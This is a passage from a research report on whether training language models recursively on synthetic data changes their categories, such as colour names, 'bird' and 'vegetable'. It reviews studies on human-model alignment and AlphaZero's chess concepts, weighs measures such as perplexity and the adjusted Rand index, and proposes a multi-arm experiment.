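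Results may be weaker outside English. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counted, for each language, the colour names that every tested model used. It found 22 in Chinese and 21 in English, but fewer than half as many in most of the other eight languages. The paper attributes the gap mainly to training data but warns that the count depends on which models it included.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of human and model groupings for everyday categories in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example each item was of its category, such as a robin or a bat as a bird. They took the internal representations of these words from more than 40 models, grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with the human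 categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT, a model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of "robin" was to its representation of "bird", and compared this with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. So the models' representations roughly reflect which things belong together, but hardly reflect which members people consider central.

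Typicality isn't part of the sorting rule, so this mismatch isn't itself re-partitioning, but it could affect later changes. If a model's idea of an unusual bird differs from ours, narrowing will remove different birds, and any boundary that depends on the remaining variety will move differently. However, similarity between representations is an indirect measure, and the models in Parikh's census that nearly always named the oak, if anything, exaggerated the human preference.

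Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress categories more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. This is harder to accept, because the models' advantage is at least partly built into the test. The score favours groups whose members lie close together in a space of model representations. The clustering algorithm searches for such groups, but human categories were never fitted to that space. The study also had to exclude closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose representations were not accessible.

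### Chess concepts learned without people

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, trained entirely on data it generated by playing against itself, with no human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal representations, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play or think like a person.

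Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, and compared the line of play that the program chose with lines it searched but did not select. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's internal space that separated the chosen line from the others. Such a direction counts as a candidate concept because it marks something stronger in the chosen line than in the others.

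They then filtered the candidates, first by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checking whether it improved on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's representations of 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of positions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving under 2% of the original candidates. Many of the discarded ones were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the percentage doesn't measure how much AlphaZero's thinking differs from human thinking.

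Finally, four grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied its solutions, and attempted new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 to 16 puzzles per player at each stage, this amounts to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 after. The players described some moves as unnatural. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn beside its own king to gain space, where a person would usually keep the king sheltered. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines mostly familiar ideas but gives them priority in different situations than people do.

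This comes close to the test that human-relative naturalness requires, since people saw the system's own examples and then had to extend them to new cases. They partly succeeded, which suggests that people can learn even a category from outside human practice. The evidence is limited, though. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the players chose moves instead of sorting positions. The participants were also among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another version of AlphaZero.

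### Where the convergence comes from

Models might converge on human-like categories because they already learned those categories from human text, because any efficient category system tends to resemble a human one, or because the world falls into groups that a good learner will find. All three could contribute, but they have different implications for recursive training.

Human text is the most obvious explanation for the language models' human-like categories. In Imel and Zaslavsky's chains, every learner was the same model with the same weights, which human text had shaped. The made-up words prevented the model from simply repeating English, but it could still use what it knew about colours, and it may well have recognised the three numbers in each prompt as a colour code. Models named colours less like English speakers when the numbers came from CIELAB, a coordinate system designed to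 match human perception but much rarer online. Gemini also struggled with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them when the prompt gave these as pairs of numbers, but it formed increasingly compact categories once it saw pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suspect that it struggled with the number pairs because no text online explains what they look like.

But human text can't explain the results from Carlsson and colleagues' agents, which had never read any. The results support the idea that transmission and communication lead to efficient systems, many of which resemble human ones. Human colour perception still influenced the agents, because they received colours as CIELAB coordinates and their reward depended on distances in that space. An animal that saw ultraviolet light would judge colour similarity differently, so an efficient vocabulary for it would have different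 boundaries. Efficiency therefore favours human categories only if the agents already have a human sense of similarity. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), the biases of agents trained by reinforcement learning typically don't match those of people, and researchers often have to build human-like ones in.

The structure of the world best explains the concepts that AlphaZero shares with human players. Both play by the same rules, and a player who ignores the king's safety will usually lose, so people and programs have reason to notice the same things. The explanation should also work fairly well for animals, whose features come in clusters. Things with feathers, for example, usually have beaks and lay eggs. It works less well for colour, since surfaces that look green can have little in common physically. AlphaZero's new concepts also show that learners facing the same world can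 divide it up differently, particularly when one is much better at the task.

If the bias comes mainly from human text, recursive training could eventually weaken it. Griffiths and Kalish's result assumes that every learner has the same prior. That is roughly true if each generation starts from a model pre-trained on human text and is then trained on a limited amount of synthetic data. If the pre-training text itself becomes synthetic, or the weights carry over from one generation to the next, the prior changes and the theorem no longer guarantees that the chain converges to a fixed distribution. Categories that reflect the world's structure, such as "bird", would still have some support. A category like "vegetable", which groups tomatoes with carrots because of how people cook them, would have much less, and a model would probably have to keep learning it from people.

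## What measurements would tell the views apart

Nobody seems to have followed an everyday category such as "vegetable" through several generations of language models to see whether the later ones still sort foods as people do. Such a test could distinguish the four views. The usual measurements in recursive training can't, because they record how varied or predictable a model's text is, not what its words apply to.

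### Where the views disagree

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Does p(c | x) stay fixed as p(x) narrows? On the conservative view it does, at least for clear cases. On the view that lost cases move boundaries, it shifts in the next model that trains on the narrowed data.
2. When a model starts using a word differently, has the concept changed too? The "watchers" in o3's reasoning could be a new name for a familiar group or a group that the model didn't have before.
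3. Is a model's inductive bias close enough to the human one that repeated transmission leads towards human categories?
4. If a new category does appear, can people readily pick it up from examples?

Experiments on models alone could answer most of this, but the last question requires human participants.

### What the usual measures miss

Perplexity can improve while a model's distribution narrows. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 recursively. By the third generation, perplexity had improved from 30.9 to 25.2, while the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples had fallen from 3.48 to 2.12. Perplexity did not rise above its starting value until the fourth generation, and by the tenth it was 208. Perplexity can also worsen when a model's categories haven't changed. For example, a model that wrote "oiseau" for "bird" would predict English text badly while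 grouping animals exactly as before.

Entropy gave an earlier warning in Zhang's experiment, but it may barely shift when a model changes what it includes in a category, as the example of bats and penguins showed. The number of distinct words may also stay the same if the model still mentions penguins as often as before but no longer calls them birds.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measures whether sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without filtering of the training text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, a pattern that a simple word count would probably miss. But the score can't show whether a model has started calling bats birds, because a sentence about a bat has the same structure either way.

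Embedding spread has a similar limitation. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, treat the embeddings of a model's outputs as vectors v₁, …, vₙ and calculate

log det G, where G = Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ

The determinant of G falls sharply when the outputs concentrate in fewer directions, which makes it useful for detecting repetitive text. But G is a sum over outputs, so their order doesn't affect it. If a model that used to answer "yes" about penguins and "no" about bats now does the reverse, it produces the same two texts in a different order, and the determinant doesn't change.

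*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that diversity fell nearly to zero in language models trained on purely synthetic text, while a modest amount of real data kept diversity, entropy and perplexity healthy. This is good evidence that real data limit narrowing, but it doesn't show whether the models trained with real data kept the same categories.

### Asking about membership and similarity

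The most direct alternative is to ask every generation of the model about the same list of items. For "bird", the list would include typical members such as sparrows, rare ones such as kiwis, and near misses such as bats. For "vegetable", it would include borderline items such as tomatoes. Because the experimenters choose the items, the test covers kiwis even if a model no longer mentions them.

Suitable human data already exist. Shani and colleagues digitised ratings for 1,049 items, and for 449 of these, people rated both how typical the item was of its category and how certain they were that it belonged there. For example, they rated a dress as typical clothing and a Band-Aid as much less typical.

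For borderline items, a model's answer probabilities should be compared with the spread of human answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people often gave intermediate ratings to items that a benchmark had given all-or-nothing labels. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) shows how to use such data by predicting the proportion of people who would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Suppose 55% of people call a tomato a vegetable, and a model's probability of doing so rises from 0.55 to 0.95. Its most likely answer is still "yes", but its probability is now far from the human proportion.

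Odd-one-out questions avoid category names. A person or a model sees three items and picks the one least like the others. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS database contains 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering images of 1,854 objects. With enough answers, researchers can build a map in which similar concepts lie close together, as *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) explains. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports collecting 35,000 choices from each of 77 models.

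People disagree on many of the questions in THINGS. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from human agreement that the highest achievable accuracy is about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. Matching 60% of the human choices would therefore be quite a good result for a model.

Odd-one-out choices are better evidence about which similarities a learner finds most noticeable than about where it draws a category boundary. Given a sparrow, a penguin and a bat, someone who knows that penguins are birds might still pick the penguin because it can't fly. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) also gives examples in which people sometimes paired words by association, such as "cat" with "meow", while models paired "cat" with "rat". The paper draws no firm conclusion from so few cases.

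### Comparing groupings whatever their names

Relabelling is easy to mistake for re-partitioning if researchers only check whether a model uses the same names as people. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of items. Let N be the number of possible pairs, P the number of pairs that people group together, Q the number that the model groups together, and T the number that both group together. If the model kept the sizes of its groups but filled them at random, T would average PQ/N. The index is

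(T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, and it can be negative.

Suppose people put items a, b and c in a group called "cups", and d, e and f in a group called "bowls". Six items make 15 pairs. P is 6, and Q is 6 for each model in the table, so the chance value of T is 6 × 6 / 15, or 2.4.

| Model's "cups" | Model's "bowls" | Label agreement | T | Adjusted Rand index |
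|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | def | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| def | abc | 0% | 6 | 1 |
| abd | cef | 67% | 2 | −0.11 |

The model that swaps the two names matches none of the human labels but groups the items exactly as people do. The model that exchanges c and d matches two thirds of the labels, but only two pairs, ab and ef, are together in both its grouping and the human one, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

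With so few items, one swap has a large effect. If there were 30 cups and 30 bowls, swapping one of each would lower the index only to 0.87.

A model that sorts items at random also gets an index near 0, so a low index doesn't by itself show re-partitioning. Researchers can check for random sorting by having the model sort the items twice, in a different order each time, and comparing the two groupings.

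| Type of change | Label agreement with people | Index against people | Index between the model's two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing only | High | High | High |
| Relabelling | Low | High | High |
| Re-partitioning | Varies | Lower than before | High |
| Degeneration | Low | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The index requires every item to be in exactly one group, so it doesn't suit overlapping categories such as "bird" and "pet". It also gives large groups more weight because they contain more pairs. Suppose people sort 100 items into groups of 50, 45 and 5, and a model merges the group of 5 into the group of 45. The index is still 0.91, even though a category has disappeared. Questions about individual items are therefore still necessary.

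### A proposed experiment

This report proposes training an open model, pre-trained mostly on human text, for ten generations in each of five arms, with the same amount of training in each arm.

| Arm | Training material in each generation | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Fresh human text | The effect of further training in itself |
| Pruned | Human text with rare members of the test categories removed | The loss of rare cases alone |
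| Synthetic | Only text from the previous generation | Recursive training |
| Mixed | Text from earlier generations plus the original human text | Whether human text protects categories |
| Reward | The model's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers, with no reward for ordinary wording | Whether outcome rewards change words or concepts |

The pruned arm matters because in existing experiments on how boundaries move, any loss of rare cases usually came with other changes. If deleting mentions of kiwis and penguins from human text moves the boundary of "bird", narrowing alone can cause re-partitioning.

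In the synthetic arm, half of the runs should restart from the original model each time, as in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, and half should carry the weights forward. Restarting keeps the learner's initial bias the same, so differences between the two halves would help show whether that bias changes. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, or chance variation in one run could be mistaken for an effect of the training data.

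At each generation, researchers would count how often the model mentions rare items unprompted, to confirm that its output has narrowed. They would also ask it about the same human-judged items and have it sort them twice without giving it category names. A high index with low label agreement would indicate relabelling. In the reward arm, they should also compare how the model uses a word in its chain of thought with how it answers direct questions about membership.

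The tests also need novel items, because a model could have memorised the answers about familiar ones. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a method for abstract puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. One program generates fresh examples of the rule, another checks them, and small corruptions turn valid examples into near misses. A program can follow the examples and still interpret the rule so broadly that no solver could reasonably be expected to infer it, so the method includes a check that the new puzzles stay close to the originals. Everyday categories have no such checking program, so people would have to judge descriptions of invented animals and vessels. People and models should also learn a few made-up words from the same examples, to show whether they extend new words in the same way.

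The last measurement is how similar the model's internal representations of each pair of items are. Researchers would calculate this for every generation and compare it with the first generation and with human similarity judgements. Using pairs avoids mistaking a rearrangement of the model's internal features for a change in how it groups items.

### What each view predicts

| View | Main prediction | Result that would count against it |
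|---|---|---|
| Rare cases are lost and categories survive | The model stops mentioning kiwis but still classifies them as birds | Clear cases consistently change category in the synthetic arm |
| Reward training gives words new meanings | Words change their use in the reward arm, and if concepts change too, so do the nameless groupings | Words keep their use, or only the names change |
| Losing rare cases moves boundaries | Borderline items change category in the pruned arm, more so as more cases are removed | Borderline answers match those in the human arm despite heavy pruning |
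| Transmission favours human-like categories | Groupings in the synthetic arm move towards those of some human language | Groupings settle on a system unlike any human one |

If only the names change in the reward arm, that would rule out the claim about new concepts but not the weaker claim about new uses of words.

Testing the transmission view properly requires some chains that begin with a distorted category, such as a first training text that uses "bird" for anything that flies. If repeated transmission repairs such distortions, later generations should go back to using "bird" to mean feathered animals, even without more human text.

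More than one view could be right. The category "bird" might stay intact in every arm while "vegetable" loses its borderline members. Alternatively, human text might protect both categories from the effects of recursive training but not from the effects of rewards.

If a stable new category did appear, researchers could show people a few of the model's examples and ask them to sort new items. Their accuracy would need to be compared with how well other people learn an unfamiliar human category, such as the Russian distinction between light and dark blue, and how well they learn an arbitrary grouping. The test of AlphaZero's chess concepts on grandmasters included neither comparison. If people learned the new category about as easily as the Russian blues, the change would be re-partitioning that preserves human-relative naturalness.

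### The closest existing study

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) have already run two of the proposed arms in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, either on each model's own text or on fresh real text. By the end, the Pythia trained on its own text had 2.13 times its control's perplexity on real text, and the Gemma trained on its own text had 1.46 times its control's. The controls were needed because Pythia's perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 even when it trained on real text.

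To follow the internal changes, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Autoencoders they had trained on the original models described later synthetic generations increasingly badly. In Gemma, the effect was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Adapting the autoencoders to each generation removed most of the decline.

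In Pythia, simple classifiers trained to read task-relevant information from only one, two or five of these features did worse in the synthetic lineage, even with an adapted autoencoder. Classifiers that used all the features showed little or no loss, so the information was still there but less concentrated in individual features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after adaptation.

Gupte and colleagues explain mathematically how rotating a set of features can spread information from one feature across many without changing the space the features describe. This resembles relabelling inside the model, though that comparison is an inference. Rotation also preserves the distances between items, so it would not affect their grouping.

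The result fits the conservative view to some extent, but the researchers didn't directly test whether the models thought borderline or rare items belonged to a category. They also trained only one lineage of each kind per model. Proskurina and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They used biographies to test how a model classified the same kind of human text after each round, but only by profession.

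### Human disagreement and recited answers

Disagreement among people limits what such an experiment can show. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts chose between fine-grained dictionary senses for 307 difficult examples. They agreed with one another at 0.600, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the best models agreed with them at 0.551. With broader senses, the models fell within the range of expert disagreement. Because the fineness of the categories can affect whether a model looks human, researchers should fix the categories before testing any generation. They also need enough human judges per item to tell a changed boundary from ordinary disagreement.

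A model may also recite a human definition without applying it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* found this in older models, and Beger and colleagues found related inconsistencies in newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Across the five models they tested, the share of puzzles solved was 25 to 52 percentage points lower when a model also had to define the rule, classify examples, create and repair them, and work backwards. Some of that drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one, but the models also frequently contradicted their own rule, even when they had written a correct program for it.

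Such inconsistency exists before any recursive training, so the experiment must measure it in the original model and look for an increase. A later model might also misclassify items simply because it has become worse at answering questions. Unrelated questions in the same format would help detect this, and researchers could give more weight to model generations that still answer them well.
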